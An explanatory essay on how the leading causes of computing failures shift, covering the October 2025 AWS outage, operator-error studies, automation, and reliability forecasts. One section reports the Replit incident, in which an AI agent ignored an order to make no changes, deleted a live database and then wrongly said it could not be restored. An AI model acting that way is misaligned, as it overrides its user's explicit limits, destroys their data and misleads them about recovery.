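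On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address for the region, the Planner had written many newer plans, and a second Enactor had applied the latest. The slow Enactor overwrote the latest plan with its old one. Meanwhile, the second Enactor had started deleting plans that were many versions out of date, including the one the slow Enactor had applied.

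At 11:48 p.m., the address therefore stopped leading to any server. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so none of the Enactors could apply another plan, and engineers had to correct the records by hand. They identified DNS as the source of the problem at 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25. Customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 2:40.

But other parts of AWS had stopped working in the meantime. In EC2, which rents out virtual machines, the program that manages the physical servers holds a temporary lease on each one and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Virtual machines that were already running continued normally, but leases had been expiring since 11:48, and EC2 doesn't start new virtual machines on a server without a lease.

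When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew the leases on a very large number of servers. The attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14, engineers began to limit incoming work and restart the machines that ran the program, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

New virtual machines could then start, but the system that sends them their network settings had its own backlog, so some ran for a while without a working connection. AWS's load balancers began using some machines before their connections worked, and the automatic health checks failed. The checks repeatedly took working equipment out of service and put it back. This overloaded the checking system, which began to withdraw capacity from whole groups of data centres. Engineers turned off the automatic withdrawal at 9:36 a.m. EC2 was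 fully back to normal at 1:50 p.m., and AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 p.m.

The event lasted about 14.5 hours, but engineers had repaired the DNS records after about 2.5 hours, so most of the outage came from overload during recovery. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* names Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop among the thousands of sites and apps that crashed or slowed down. It also criticises AWS's account for not explaining why the repair took so long.

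Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates arrived late. But a defect made Redshift, AWS's service for analysing data, look up user groups in Virginia, so its customers in every region lost one way of signing in to run queries.

AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed it to continue without a source of account data if that source failed to respond, but the source responded with invalid data. Silent data corruption exposes the same weakness in a pair of processors. In both cases, the backup plan assumes that a faulty part will stop.

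The original fault was a Heisenbug, because it needed an unlikely coincidence of timing. Gray expected a second attempt to get past most such bugs, but this one damaged the records that the next attempt needed. The fault also arose from the redundancy, since a single Enactor would have had no other copy to conflict with. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It promised to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove, and to test how EC2 recovers its leases.

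AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure on the American east coast that also disrupted other services.

### Was there a network era?

The main causes of failure changed in a different order in each system, and the evidence doesn't support the idea that networks led for a time between hardware and software. At Tandem, communications lines caused only 3% of failures in 1985, and software was clearly the leading cause by 1987. In the American telephone network, cables caused more outages than any other part in the early 1990s, after software had already come first at Tandem.

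Later data don't clearly support more recent claims of a shift towards networks either. Uptime Institute's *Publicly Reported Outages 2018-19* found that IT and network problems had become more likely to cause major public outages, whereas power had been a bigger cause a year or two earlier. But in Uptime's surveys of data centres, power's share rose from 2020 to 2024. The two sources count different outages, so both trends may be real.

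Meza and colleagues cite the study by Gunawi and colleagues as evidence that networks were the second-largest cause of cloud outages, but networks, upgrades and bugs caused nearly equal numbers of outages in that study. *Cloud Uptime Archive* found that configuration errors were the most common cause in the 2020 failure reports for Microsoft's and Google's clouds, followed by overload and then networks.

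The evidence suggests that the leading cause of failure differs between systems. It is power in data centres, cables among publicly reported outages, and planned work in at least two large private networks. The rise in cable failures may continue, but a single year of news reports isn't enough to show a lasting change.

The category "network" also differs from "hardware" and "software" because it describes where a failure happened rather than what went wrong. A switch can fail because of a broken part, a bug or a technician's mistake. Uptime lists the AWS outage under "networking system/configuration error", while AWS attributes it to a defect in its software.

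The number of services that a single fault can stop has changed more clearly. A company that rents its computers from AWS would probably record the October outage as a failure of its provider, a category that Uptime's surveys also include. Thousands of companies could therefore record one software fault in Virginia as a provider failure rather than a software failure.

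## Human operators and the automation that replaces them

A company that rents its computers from a cloud provider no longer replaces broken discs, but its staff still choose the settings, install the software and decide when to change it. Their mistakes in this work count as operator error, which was the leading cause of failure in Gray's 1985 table for Tandem, in several sets of figures for telephone switches, and in later studies of large websites and of VAX computers.

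### Three internet services

*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) studied three services that shared their records anonymously. Online was a portal with email and newsgroups, Content hosted files for customers, and ReadMostly had users who read data far more often than they changed it. Each ran on hundreds or thousands of machines in more than one data centre.

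The study treats operators as a component of the system, like a disc or a program. A component failure counts as a *service failure* if it could keep users from part of the service or make the service noticeably worse. Oppenheimer and colleagues attributed each service failure to the first component that failed in the chain of events, whereas they say Gray used the last. The difference matters only when chains are long, and almost all of theirs had one or two links.

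Online had 296 component failures in seven months, of which 40 became service failures. Content had 205 in three months, of which 56 became service failures. Redundancy and repair therefore hid about 81% of the component failures from users. To study the causes, the researchers added 21 more service failures from Online and 21 from ReadMostly, for a total of 138.

Operator error was the largest single cause of service failures at Online and Content. In early samples, operators caused 7 of 16 failures at Online and 10 of 20 at Content. Percentages from so few failures are very uncertain. Even if the 16 were a random sample, operators' true share at Online could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. But operator error was still the largest cause in the extended samples of 61 and 56 failures.

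At ReadMostly, 16 of the 21 service failures involved the network, and operators caused only 4. These categories overlap, because 3 of the 4 operator errors concerned network equipment. The cause of another 7 network failures remained unknown, often because it lay inside another company's network. Oppenheimer and colleagues think ReadMostly had fewer problems of other kinds because its software was simpler and better tested, it had more spare machines, and its staff made fewer day-to-day changes.

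One month of records from Content shows why operator error ranked so high. The table covers the four commonest kinds of component failure.

| First component to fail | Component failures | Service failures | Share that reached users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator working on servers | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Server software | 41 | 5 | 12% |
| Network, cause unknown | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Server hardware | 4 | 0 | 0% |

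Software failed more than twice as often as operators did, but operators caused nearly twice as many service failures. If Content had masked operator errors as well as it masked software faults, about 2 of the 18 operator errors would have reached users instead of 9, and software would have been the leading cause of service failures.

Spare machines give little protection against operators' mistakes, because an operator often edits a file that controls the whole service or a large part of it, including the spares. At Online, an operator accidentally shut down three of the six servers for a group of users by giving the same command three times. Nobody could restart them remotely, so someone had to travel to the data centre. For 37 minutes, those users had half the normal performance on some services.

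More than half of the operator errors that caused service failures were configuration mistakes, and at one service nearly all were. Operator errors often took much longer to repair than other failures, although repair times depend partly on how urgent the staff considered each problem.

Sometimes the operator worked for another company. A supplier of one of Online's services changed its settings to restrict which addresses could connect, and accidentally locked out Online's customers. The supplier would presumably record this as an operator error, while Online would record it as a supplier failure.

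### System management on VAX and Windows machines

Digital Equipment Corporation, which made the VAX computers and their operating system, OpenVMS, collected logs automatically from its customers' machines. Murphy and Gent's *Measuring System and Software Reliability using an Automated Data Collection Process* describes how. Oppenheimer and colleagues report that in the study's 1993 results, system management caused slightly more than half of crashes, software about 20% and hardware about 10%. Huang says system management included installing applications incorrectly and configuring the system badly.

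*Closing the Gap in Failure Analysis* (Murphy, Garzia and Suri) compares these figures with those for 1985 and concludes that software and human errors were driving the trend. But the figures are shares of crashes, so they don't show whether people were making more mistakes.

Only 10% of interruptions on these machines were crashes. Operators caused the other 90% by shutting the machines down, usually to work on the system. Mistakes in system management caused about half of the crashes, or about 5% of all interruptions. If the shutdowns are included, people caused about 95% of interruptions, but most of those shutdowns were presumably deliberate and many were necessary.

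Microsoft's figures for Windows NT 4.0, from a few years later, include no failures caused by system management. Murphy and Levidow (2000), in *Windows 2000 Dependability*, trace 43% of NT failures to the core of the operating system, 32% to device drivers and other third-party drivers, 13% to hardware and 12% to anti-virus programs. They attribute the contrast with OpenVMS to how the two companies collected their data. Digital's engineers had examined every failure on the machines they studied, but Microsoft counted bug reports. A system manager who caused a crash and then corrected the mistake had no reason to report a bug to Microsoft.

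Murphy and Levidow acknowledge that system management must also have caused many of NT's failures. If it caused half of NT's failures, as it did on OpenVMS, the core's share would fall from 43% to about 21%. Microsoft tried several other ways of measuring the causes of failures at customers' sites, but none fully succeeded.

Figures from two leading manufacturers gave opposite impressions of how much operators contributed to failures, mostly because the reports came from different sources. Gray had warned of the same problem at Tandem.

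### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automating a process can make its operators more important. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where computers were taking over work such as controlling temperatures and flows. Designers often regard the operator as the unreliable part of the system and automate as much of the work as they can. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers couldn't automate, often including the hardest ones.

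One of these tasks is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this badly. They can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. They lose skills they rarely use, and operators who haven't been controlling the process don't have its current state in mind. The automatic system may also compensate for a growing fault until it no longer can, so the operator learns of the fault late. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

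Masking has the same effect in computing. When a spare takes over from a broken server, users notice nothing, and the operator may not notice either. The problems that reach people are the ones automatic repairs couldn't handle. AWS normally renewed the leases on its physical servers automatically. In the October 2025 outage, so many leases expired at once that the renewals kept timing out. Engineers had no established procedure for this and had to work one out during the outage.

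Automation also lets fewer people run more machines. According to Murphy and colleagues, many people normally managed one system in the 1970s, but by the mid-2000s one person often managed hundreds. They add that separate groups had once looked after a database's hardware, operating system, configuration and development, but by then a single developer could do all four jobs. One person's mistake can therefore affect more machines, and fewer colleagues have the specialist knowledge to notice it.

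The same paper claims that early reliability researchers could largely ignore the people who ran telephone exchanges, because the staff were well trained and their tasks well defined. Training and clear procedures may have kept mistakes few, but operations was still the largest category in AT&T's 1978 figures, which makes the claim doubtful.

Bainbridge's argument doesn't fit all the evidence from the internet services. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that most operator errors happened during normal maintenance, such as adding machines or upgrading software, and only a minority happened while someone was fixing another problem. Their rule for assigning causes may exaggerate this difference, because it attributes each failure to the first component that failed. If a disc fails and an operator makes matters worse while replacing it, the failure counts as hardware. But nearly all of the chains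 of failures were short, so the rule can't have hidden many operator mistakes.

Lack of practice in emergencies therefore explains why some failures last so long, but not why most of the operator failures at these services began. Those began with ordinary changes, and the services had few ways to stop a wrong change from reaching every machine. An upgrade can also be unfamiliar to staff who upgrade something every week, because each new version is different.

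The operators' own tools made this worse. At Content, more than 15% of the problem reports concerned the machines and services that staff used for administration. All three companies gave these tools less redundancy and testing than the systems customers used, apparently because they assumed operators could work around any problem.

### Is "human error" a cause?

Several accident researchers object to counting human error as a cause. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished operators' mistakes from what he called latent failures, such as bad designs and management decisions, which can exist for years before they contribute to an accident. The operator's mistake comes last and is easy to see, so investigators tend to stop there. In *Behind Human Error* (1994), David Woods, Richard Cook and colleagues argued that "human error" is a judgement people make after they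 know the outcome. The same action might have passed for good practice if the outcome had been different.

Cook, an anaesthetist, also pointed out in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that operators continually prevent accidents. A tally of failures includes the times they made things worse but not the times they rescued the system. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), the aviation safety researcher Sidney Dekker advised investigators to find out why an action made sense to the person at the time.

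An incident during the study of the three internet services illustrates the difficulty. One service kept its problem records in a database, with a copy on a second machine and, supposedly, another on tape. The tape backup had not worked for a year and a half because of a configuration problem. Staff knew this but gave it a low priority because they had the copy on the second machine. One night the disc with the original failed. Later that night, before anyone had noticed, an operator wiped the second machine to reinstall its software and destroyed the last copy.

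Oppenheimer and colleagues question whether it was an operator error to wipe the machine, since the operator didn't know the original had gone, or to leave the tape backup broken. They count both as operator errors, but understandable ones. By their own rule, though, the cause depends on where the chain of failures starts. It starts with the tape configuration if the broken backup counts as the first failure, and with the disc if it doesn't. Wiping the machine comes last either way. Redundancy also contributed by hiding that only one copy was left.

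Companies' own records are not reliable in such cases. The operators at these services often filled in the forms incorrectly, so the stated cause or start time contradicted the account written while they dealt with the problem. The researchers therefore ignored the forms and read the accounts.

Despite this objection, counting operator errors can show which tools and procedures need to change. Another of Online's failures began when an operator configured a mail server without the program that looks up usernames. The operator didn't know that the server also handled newsgroup messages and used this program to check who had sent them. When the check failed, the server discarded the message without notifying anyone. Users eventually noticed that their messages were missing. Recording this as a wrong configuration due to a hidden dependency suggests adding a tool that displays which programs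 depend on which, and making the server report the messages it discards.

For 40 of Online's service failures, Oppenheimer and colleagues judged which precautions would have helped. Testing the live system, for instance by posting a message and checking that it appears, would have prevented or reduced 26 of them. Better detection and reporting of failures would have shortened more than 10, and more redundancy would have helped with 9. These judgements were made in hindsight and cover failures of every kind, including software faults, but they suggest that better tests would have done more for this service than extra machines. The researchers also recommend programs that check configuration files for mistakes before anyone uses the files.

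Microsoft made changes of this kind to Windows. Installing a program on Windows NT often meant answering technical questions, and a wrong answer could leave the system prone to errors. An installation could also overwrite files that other programs needed. Murphy and Levidow describe these as problems with the installation process, though someone counting failures might blame the person who ran the installer. Windows 2000 protected the shared files and restored them if something changed them.

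Microsoft also redesigned the system so that 60 kinds of configuration change no longer required a restart, because any work on a system gives people a chance to make a mistake. At one customer with 1,180 servers, 20% of outages were restarts that staff had scheduled as a precaution, while removing every defect in the core of NT would have prevented at most 6%. Microsoft would have had little reason to work on restarts if it had looked only at bugs. Staff at sites that scheduled these restarts often couldn't say why, except that they believed the machines ran better afterwards.

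The objection is therefore convincing when an investigation stops at "human error", but much less so when the record also includes what the person was trying to do and what would have caught the mistake. However, we can't judge how good operators are by the share of failures due to human error, because nobody counts the mistakes they avoid or repair.

### How Uptime counts human error

Uptime Institute partly meets the objection by treating human error as a contributing factor, meaning a condition without which the failure would have been less likely or less severe. Donnellan and colleagues give the example of a generator that fails to start because of a maintenance mistake, which usually counts as a power problem. Their list of severe outages in 2025 includes an 11-hour interruption to the financial exchange operator CME. Someone maintaining the cooling system at a CyrusOne data centre made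 a procedural error that caused a chiller to fail. The list gives the cause as "cooling failure", whereas Gray would have classified it under maintenance.

In Uptime's 2026 survey, 92% of 220 respondents said that human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant, serious or severe outages over the previous three years. About 30% called it a minor contributor, about 30% a moderate one and about 30% a major one. The survey doesn't establish Donnellan and colleagues' claim that human error contributes to nine out of ten outages, because a respondent who had five outages, only one of which involved a mistake, could give the same answer as one whose outages all did. Uptime's historical estimate for major outages is lower, between two-thirds and four-fifths.

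When asked how people had contributed, 59% of 199 respondents chose staff failing to follow procedures. Respondents could select up to three answers, so the categories overlap. Dekker would ask why staff didn't follow the procedures, and some respondents cited incorrect procedures or too few staff, which are possible reasons. In a separate survey, 87% of 98 operators who had had an impactful outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

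A contributing factor present in nearly every outage doesn't help much in deciding what to fix. But if Uptime had made human error a primary cause, that category would probably have included many of the power, cooling and network failures, and the report would no longer show which equipment was involved. Recording the equipment and the human contribution separately preserves that information.

Donnellan and colleagues see signs that the risk is moving from operators' errors towards faults in the software itself. Among the 74 respondents with major outages of IT systems or software, 53% named firmware or software faults as a common cause, and 51% named configuration or change management, the most common answer in previous years. The difference is one respondent, so this is very weak evidence of a shift.

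### When an AI agent is the operator

An *AI agent* is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Companies now let agents do some of the work that operators and programmers used to do, including changing live systems. Donnellan and colleagues think that AI could reduce configuration errors or introduce errors of its own.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin publicly described a failure of an agent made by the company Replit, which builds and runs applications from instructions in ordinary language. He was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. It nevertheless ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records of more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

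Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged that the deletion was unacceptable and should not have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one. The company also planned a mode in which users could discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any. Lemkin emphasises that the agent disobeyed him, but Replit's main remedies limit what an agent can change.

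The studies described above would classify this failure differently. Under Oppenheimer and colleagues' rule, the agent would be the cause because it was the first component to fail. It is less clear whether that is an operator error or a software fault. The agent is a program, but it was doing an operator's job, and the database correctly carried out a valid command. The classification depends on whether "operator" includes programs that do this work, which would make the failure an operator error rather than a software fault. Under Uptime's approach, the primary cause might be the missing separation between the databases, with the agent's action as a contributing factor.

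Changing one candidate at a time helps to compare them. A human contractor who had the same access and typed the same command would also have deleted the data, so the agent's permissions mattered whoever used them. If the agent had had read-only access to the live database, the command would have failed. On these facts, the supervisor is the least convincing choice, because the result would probably have been the same with a different one. Lemkin had already forbidden changes, and the system didn't ask him to approve this one.

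The supervisor would matter more if the system had asked for approval and they had clicked "yes" without reading the command. Even then, Bainbridge's argument is a reason to be cautious about blaming them. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless commands a day is doing the kind of monitoring that people do badly, and may no longer do enough of the work themselves to recognise a dangerous one. If a company relies on such approvals, the design is partly at fault when a supervisor misses a bad command.

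The record needs to name both who or what acted and which safeguard was missing, much as the American telephone reports separated the direct cause from the root cause. A human contractor would probably have obeyed the instruction to change nothing, so the agent's behavior matters as well as its access. If the records list every such failure only as an access problem, nobody can tell whether a new version of an agent ignores instructions more often than the last one. But if they list only the agent, the company may replace the model and leave the next one with the same access.

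The choice of classification also affects reputations. A company that sells agents would rather attribute a failure to its customer's settings than to the agent, and the customer has the opposite incentive. An outsider may have only their two accounts. Replit accepted responsibility, but it supplied both the agent and the database, so it had no customer's administrator to blame.

To tell whether agents are safer than people, someone has to count the changes each makes, as well as label the failures accurately. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a week, 800 by agents and 200 by people. If agents cause 6 failures and people cause 4, agents are the leading cause, with 60% of the total, but they fail in 0.75% of their changes, compared with 2% for people. If people had made all 1,000 changes and failed at the same 2% rate, there would have been 20 failures instead of 10. The comparison would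 still be unfair if people kept the difficult changes for themselves, as Bainbridge would expect.

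## Can the next dominant cause be forecast?

Suppose the company that makes 1,000 changes a week lets its agents make 950 of them instead of 800. If the failure rates per change for agents and for people stay the same, the agents' share of failures rises from 60% to about 88%, while total failures fall from 10 a week to about 8. To make this forecast, the company needs to know how many changes agents and people will each make, and how often each group's changes fail.

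The easiest forecast is that a known cause will shrink. It requires several years of failure rates for that cause and a reason to expect the trend to continue, such as a better design. To forecast that a known cause will become the largest, an engineer also needs the rates and trends of all the other causes, because each cause's share depends on every rate. A cause that nobody has yet categorized has no rate to extrapolate.

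A record that contains no failures of a given kind can still be used to estimate an upper limit on their rate. If the true rate is r per system-year, the probability of seeing none in n system-years is e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is about 3. The rate is therefore probably below 3/n. Gray had no reports of outages from cooling or air conditioning in about 1,300 system-years, so their rate was probably below 2.3 per 1,000 system-years, about a ninth of software's. But this method works only for causes that someone has thought of and that customers report.

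Unexplained failures are a better place to look for a new cause. In Facebook's network, more incidents had an undetermined cause than had any single known cause. If one unrecognised problem caused most of those incidents, it was already the leading cause.

### What Gray expected

In 1985, Gray predicted that hardware would keep improving. He wrote that the trend for software and system administration "is not positive", because systems were getting more complex.

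His later census confirmed the hardware forecast. The software forecast is hard to judge, because "not positive" could mean that software would fail more often or only that it wouldn't improve. Software's share of outages rose, but its failure rate may have risen or fallen.

Gray's forecast for administration was partly wrong, because he counted maintenance as administration and maintenance failures became much rarer. But he had made simpler administration and maintenance his top priority, and Tandem's newest discs already needed no scheduled maintenance and no specially trained engineer to install them. Tandem may have avoided the trend Gray expected by acting on the analysis behind his forecast.

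Gray didn't predict in 1985 that software would become the leading cause of failure, and he called the later figures "a dramatic shift". He couldn't have predicted it from his own table alone, because he would also have needed to know that maintenance would improve. If only hardware failures had disappeared, administration would still have led with about 51% of failures, compared with 30% for software.

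His forecast also applied only to machines like Tandem's. Hardware was still the leading cause of failure for INPUT's mainframe users in 1989, so a mainframe owner who prepared mainly for software failures would have focused on the wrong cause.

In their 1991 survey, Gray and Siewiorek expected general-purpose systems to run in pairs at distant sites within the decade, which would mask fires, power cuts and some operator mistakes. The three internet services that Oppenheimer and colleagues studied did use more than one data centre by the early 2000s, but these were large services with their own engineers. Many smaller services still depend on a single region, as the AWS outage of October 2025 showed. Even with this remedy, operator error remained the largest cause of failure at two of the three services studied, because one mistaken command could reach more than one site.

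### Radiation errors in logic circuits

Later forecasters expected hardware to become a major problem again, partly because of radiation. Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits a chip can release a small electric charge. The charge may flip a bit in memory without damaging the chip, an event called a *soft error*. By 2002, designers commonly protected memory with error-correcting codes, but they had no cheap way to protect logic circuits, the parts of a chip that calculate.

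Logic circuits have some natural protection. The charge creates a brief pulse, which does harm only if a latch, a small memory element at the end of the circuit, records it. The pulse may fade on the way, arrive when the latch isn't recording, or have no effect because another input determines the result.

Shivakumar, Kistler and colleagues (2002), in *Modeling the Effect of Technology Trends on the Soft Error Rate*, calculated how this protection would change as transistors shrank. They started from an existing formula for memory:

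soft error rate ∝ F × A × exp(−Q_crit / Q_s)

F is the flow of neutrons and A is the area of the circuit that they can upset. Q_crit is the smallest charge that causes an error, and Q_s measures how efficiently the circuit collects charge. Because the error rate depends exponentially on the ratio Q_crit/Q_s, it grows about 66 million times if the ratio falls from 20 to 2.

For logic circuits, the ratio was high in 1992 but falling fast, because it takes less charge to upset a smaller circuit. Shivakumar and colleagues forecast that logic errors per chip would increase about a billionfold between 1992 and 2011. In their model, the number of transistors per chip would grow only about 144-fold, so most of the forecast increase came from circuits becoming easier to upset.

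They described the resulting rate as "comparable" to that of unprotected memory, although their detailed results put it within a factor of 100. Logic could still become the leading source of soft errors, because error-correcting codes would correct most of the memory errors. This is Gray's argument about software, applied to the parts of a chip.

Logic errors did not rise as predicted in 2002. Chatterjee (2020), in *From MOSFETs to FinFETs*, found that latches were still by far the largest source of soft errors and that logic errors were unlikely to reach the predicted levels. One reason is that clock speeds stopped rising between about 2005 and 2007, when faster chips began to overheat. A faster clock gives latches more chances per second to record a stray pulse. Shivakumar and colleagues considered clock cycles as short as six gate delays, which would mean about 9 GHz for the smallest chips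 in their study, by their own rule of thumb for the length of a gate delay. Chatterjee gives 3.5 GHz as typical of real processors and 5 GHz as roughly the limit.

Supply voltages also fell more slowly than transistors shrank, and a circuit at a higher voltage takes more charge to upset. Later, manufacturers adopted FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that collects less charge. FinFETs help explain why logic errors have stayed rare, but they came into general use too late to explain the failed forecast for 2011. The model also left out cases in which a gate's other inputs determine its output despite an error, so it overstated logic errors from the start.

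Chatterjee's evidence tests the forecast only indirectly. Most of the measurements used alpha particles, which come from impurities in a chip's packaging, while the forecast was about neutrons. The FinFET tests that recorded no logic errors went up to only 1.2 GHz, well below the speed of a normal processor. But the forecast was for an enormous increase, and a large part of that increase depended on clock speeds that manufacturers never reached.

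Chip makers averted these errors when they stopped raising clock speeds, which they did to limit heat and not because of the warning. The reasoning behind the warning may still hold for spacecraft with fast processors. Chatterjee expects logic errors to be a serious hazard there, since designers of space electronics protect nearly all the latches.

Silent hardware errors later became a concern in data centres, but Google's engineers mainly suspected manufacturing defects rather than radiation. Someone who had prepared for the 2002 forecast by making processors check their own calculations would also have been protected against some of these defects, even though the forecast didn't include them.

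### Supercomputers that would never stay up

The other concern was the number of parts. The first *petascale* supercomputers, which do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, appeared in 2008. The American defence research agency DARPA had already commissioned a study of *exascale* machines, a thousand times faster, which it hoped to see by about 2015. According to *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the first exascale machine, the DARPA group named four main challenges and ranked resilience to failures as the least difficult, after power, memory and the coordination of up to a billion processor cores. Besides the growing number of parts, the group worried about lower voltages and new kinds of failure in smaller circuits.

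Geist (2011) was gloomier, writing in *Fault-Tolerance Challenges and Solutions* that an exascale machine built with the technology of the day would run for only "minutes or seconds" between failures. Measurements from Oak Ridge, the American laboratory where he worked, show how he could have reached that figure. Gupta, Tiwari and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reliability of HPC systems* that Jaguar XT5, one version of a petascale machine there, failed every 22.67 hours on average. A thousand such machines working as one would fail every 22.67 / 1,000 hours, or about 82 seconds.

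*Toward Exascale Resilience* (2014) gave a milder forecast of errors "many times per day", which was about right. In 2022, Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, became the first machine to pass the exascale mark on a standard test. Data Center Dynamics' *Frontier supercomputer suffering daily hardware failures during testing* reported that the program director, Justin Whitt, told an interviewer that the mean time between failures on a system of this size is "hours, it's not days". New machines usually have extra faults, but a later paper also gives a figure of a few hours for Frontier.

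If "hours" means three hours, Frontier ran about 130 times as long between failures as a thousand Jaguars would have. The table shows a possible reason. The older machines' node counts (a node is a separate computer) are calculated from Gupta and colleagues' figures, and Frontier's is calculated from its storage capacity. The range for Frontier assumes that "hours" means 3 to 12 hours.

| Machine | Nodes | MTBF (hours) | Node-years per failure |
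|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar XT4 | 7,800 | 36.9 | 33 |
| Jaguar XT5 | 18,700 | 22.7 | 48 |
| Jaguar XK6 | 18,700 | 8.9 | 19 |
| Titan | 18,700 | 14.5 | 31 |
| Eos | 740 | 189 | 16 |
| Frontier | 9,400 | 3 to 12 | 3 to 13 |

Frontier's nodes appear to fail more often than those of the older machines, although the sources may not count the same events. But Frontier has only half as many nodes as Jaguar XT5, and each does the work of more than a thousand of Jaguar's, mostly because of its four GPUs. Geist's warning applied to an exascale machine built from 2011 parts, but designers waited for faster parts and needed far fewer of them.

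They had other reasons to want fast nodes, including the cost of electricity, so the warnings probably contributed little to this part of the improvement. The warnings did affect how machines recover. Geist expected checkpoints to take longer as problems grew, while failures left less time to make them. A study by the French institute INRIA proposed saving checkpoints in memory or on solid-state drives instead of discs, according to HPCwire's *The Other Exascale Challenge* (2010). It also implied that application programmers would eventually have to write code that detects failures and repeats lost work.

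Frontier has solid-state drives in every node, mainly so that simulations can write their data quickly. At the drives' rated speed, a node can save its 512 gibibytes of main memory in a little over two minutes. Saving every node's memory to the shared hard discs instead would take about 19 minutes. A machine that fails every three hours can spare two minutes much more easily than 19, but a copy on a node's own drives is of little use if that node breaks.

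*Frontier* states that the DARPA report informed the US Department of Energy's strategy. Researchers from industry, government and universities also spent a week on the problem in 2012, at the workshop that produced *Addressing failures in exascale computing*. Two years later, *Toward Exascale Resilience* described "extraordinary technical progress" but still considered the problem unsolved. So the forecast prompted work on the problem, and some of that work probably reduced the time lost to failures. Nobody can measure how much, because Frontier can't be compared with an otherwise identical machine whose designers ignored the problem.

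Forecasters can make it easier to tell an averted problem from a wrong assumption by publishing separate forecasts of how many parts or operations there will be and how often each will fail. If the number of parts or operations grows as expected, but engineers respond to the forecast by making each one fail less often, they have averted the problem. If that number never grows, the forecaster made a wrong assumption. The exascale and logic circuit forecasts both failed mostly in the second way.

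Hardware did not become the dominant cause of failed jobs on every supercomputer. *Understanding failures through lifetime top level supercomputer*, which analyzed five years of data from one leading machine, found that users caused most failures, especially through programs that ran out of memory. GPUs caused most of the hardware failures. The exascale forecasters had estimated how often hardware would fail, but predicting hardware's share of failures also requires an estimate of how often users' programs will fail. Their reasoning worked better for AI training, where one program runs for weeks on thousands of GPUs.

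Geist also listed rising rates of silent errors among the challenges, ten years before Meta and Google drew attention to processors that miscalculate. Of these forecasts, this one came closest to predicting a new category. He was right that silent errors would matter, but Google's data don't show whether the rate per chip rose, and he gave no figure to test.

### Predicting the bugs that remain

Software engineers have made quantitative forecasts since the 1970s with *software reliability growth models*. These estimate how many faults remain in a program from how quickly testers are finding them. Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published one of the best known in 1979. If a program starts with a faults, and testers find each remaining fault at a rate b per hour, then the expected number found after t hours is

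m(t) = a × (1 − e^(−bt))

Suppose testers find and fix 60 faults in the first 100 hours and 24 in the next 100. The second number is 40% of the first, so e^(−100b) = 0.4 and b is about 0.0092 per hour. This means the testers found 60% of all the faults in the first 100 hours, so the total, a, is 60 / 0.6 = 100. They have found 84, so 16 should remain. The model predicts that they will find about 10 more in the next 100 hours, and that only one fault will remain after about 500 hours of testing in total.

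The estimate is imprecise. If the testers had found 30 faults in the second period instead of 24, a would be 120, and the estimated number of remaining faults would be 30 instead of 16. Chance could easily produce a difference of six. The model also assumes that fixes never introduce new faults and that all faults are equally easy to find. Adams's study of IBM's software contradicts the second assumption. Testers find the frequent bugs first, so many rare ones may remain when the model's estimate of remaining faults is close to zero.

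Engineers can still use the model to decide when to release a program, as long as customers will use it much as the testers did. But *a* is estimated from faults that the tests could reveal. At CrowdStrike, every test and every earlier file had a wildcard in the 21st field, so no amount of this testing would have produced the failure of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million machines. A growth model fitted to those tests would have shown Falcon becoming steadily more reliable before the failure.

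A new source of failure or a new version of the program adds faults that were not counted in *a*. The model also describes only one program. It can forecast that bugs in that program will become rarer, but not whether operator errors or power cuts will replace them as the main cause of outages.

### Looking for growing exposure

An engineer who wants to know what might come next can list the known faults and estimate each one's failure rate as

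failures per year = exposures per year × probability of a fault × probability that nothing masks it

Exposure might be the hours a disc runs or the number of changes an operator makes. A fault is worrying if the system can't mask it and its exposure is growing quickly, even if it causes few failures today.

Suppose the leading cause produces a steady 40 failures a year, and another produces 5 but doubles every year. The second cause will catch up in three years. If it started at 2.5 failures a year instead, it would take four years, so a twofold error in the starting rate moves the date by only one year. The growth rate matters more. If the second cause doubles every two years, it takes six years to catch up, and if its growth stops after two years of annual doubling, it stays at 20 failures a year and never catches up.

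With this method, someone in 2022 who guessed how large AI training jobs would become could have predicted that hardware would be the main cause of failure. BLOOM's developers used 384 GPUs that year, and Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3 two years later, about 43 times as many. Each job still ran only one program, and a synchronous job can't mask the loss of a GPU.

But the choice looks easier in hindsight than it was. In 2002, the same method pointed to logic circuits, which had no error correction and which designers planned to run faster and put on each chip in greater numbers. The method gives a reasonable list of candidates, but their ranking depends on how long each kind of growth lasts, which failure data don't show.

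Such a forecast also requires an accurate measure of how often redundancy masks failures. Engineers at AWS could have counted how often one copy of the program that updates DynamoDB's addresses failed and how often another took over. Those counts would have shown redundancy working well until the night two copies interfered with each other.

### Perrow's objection

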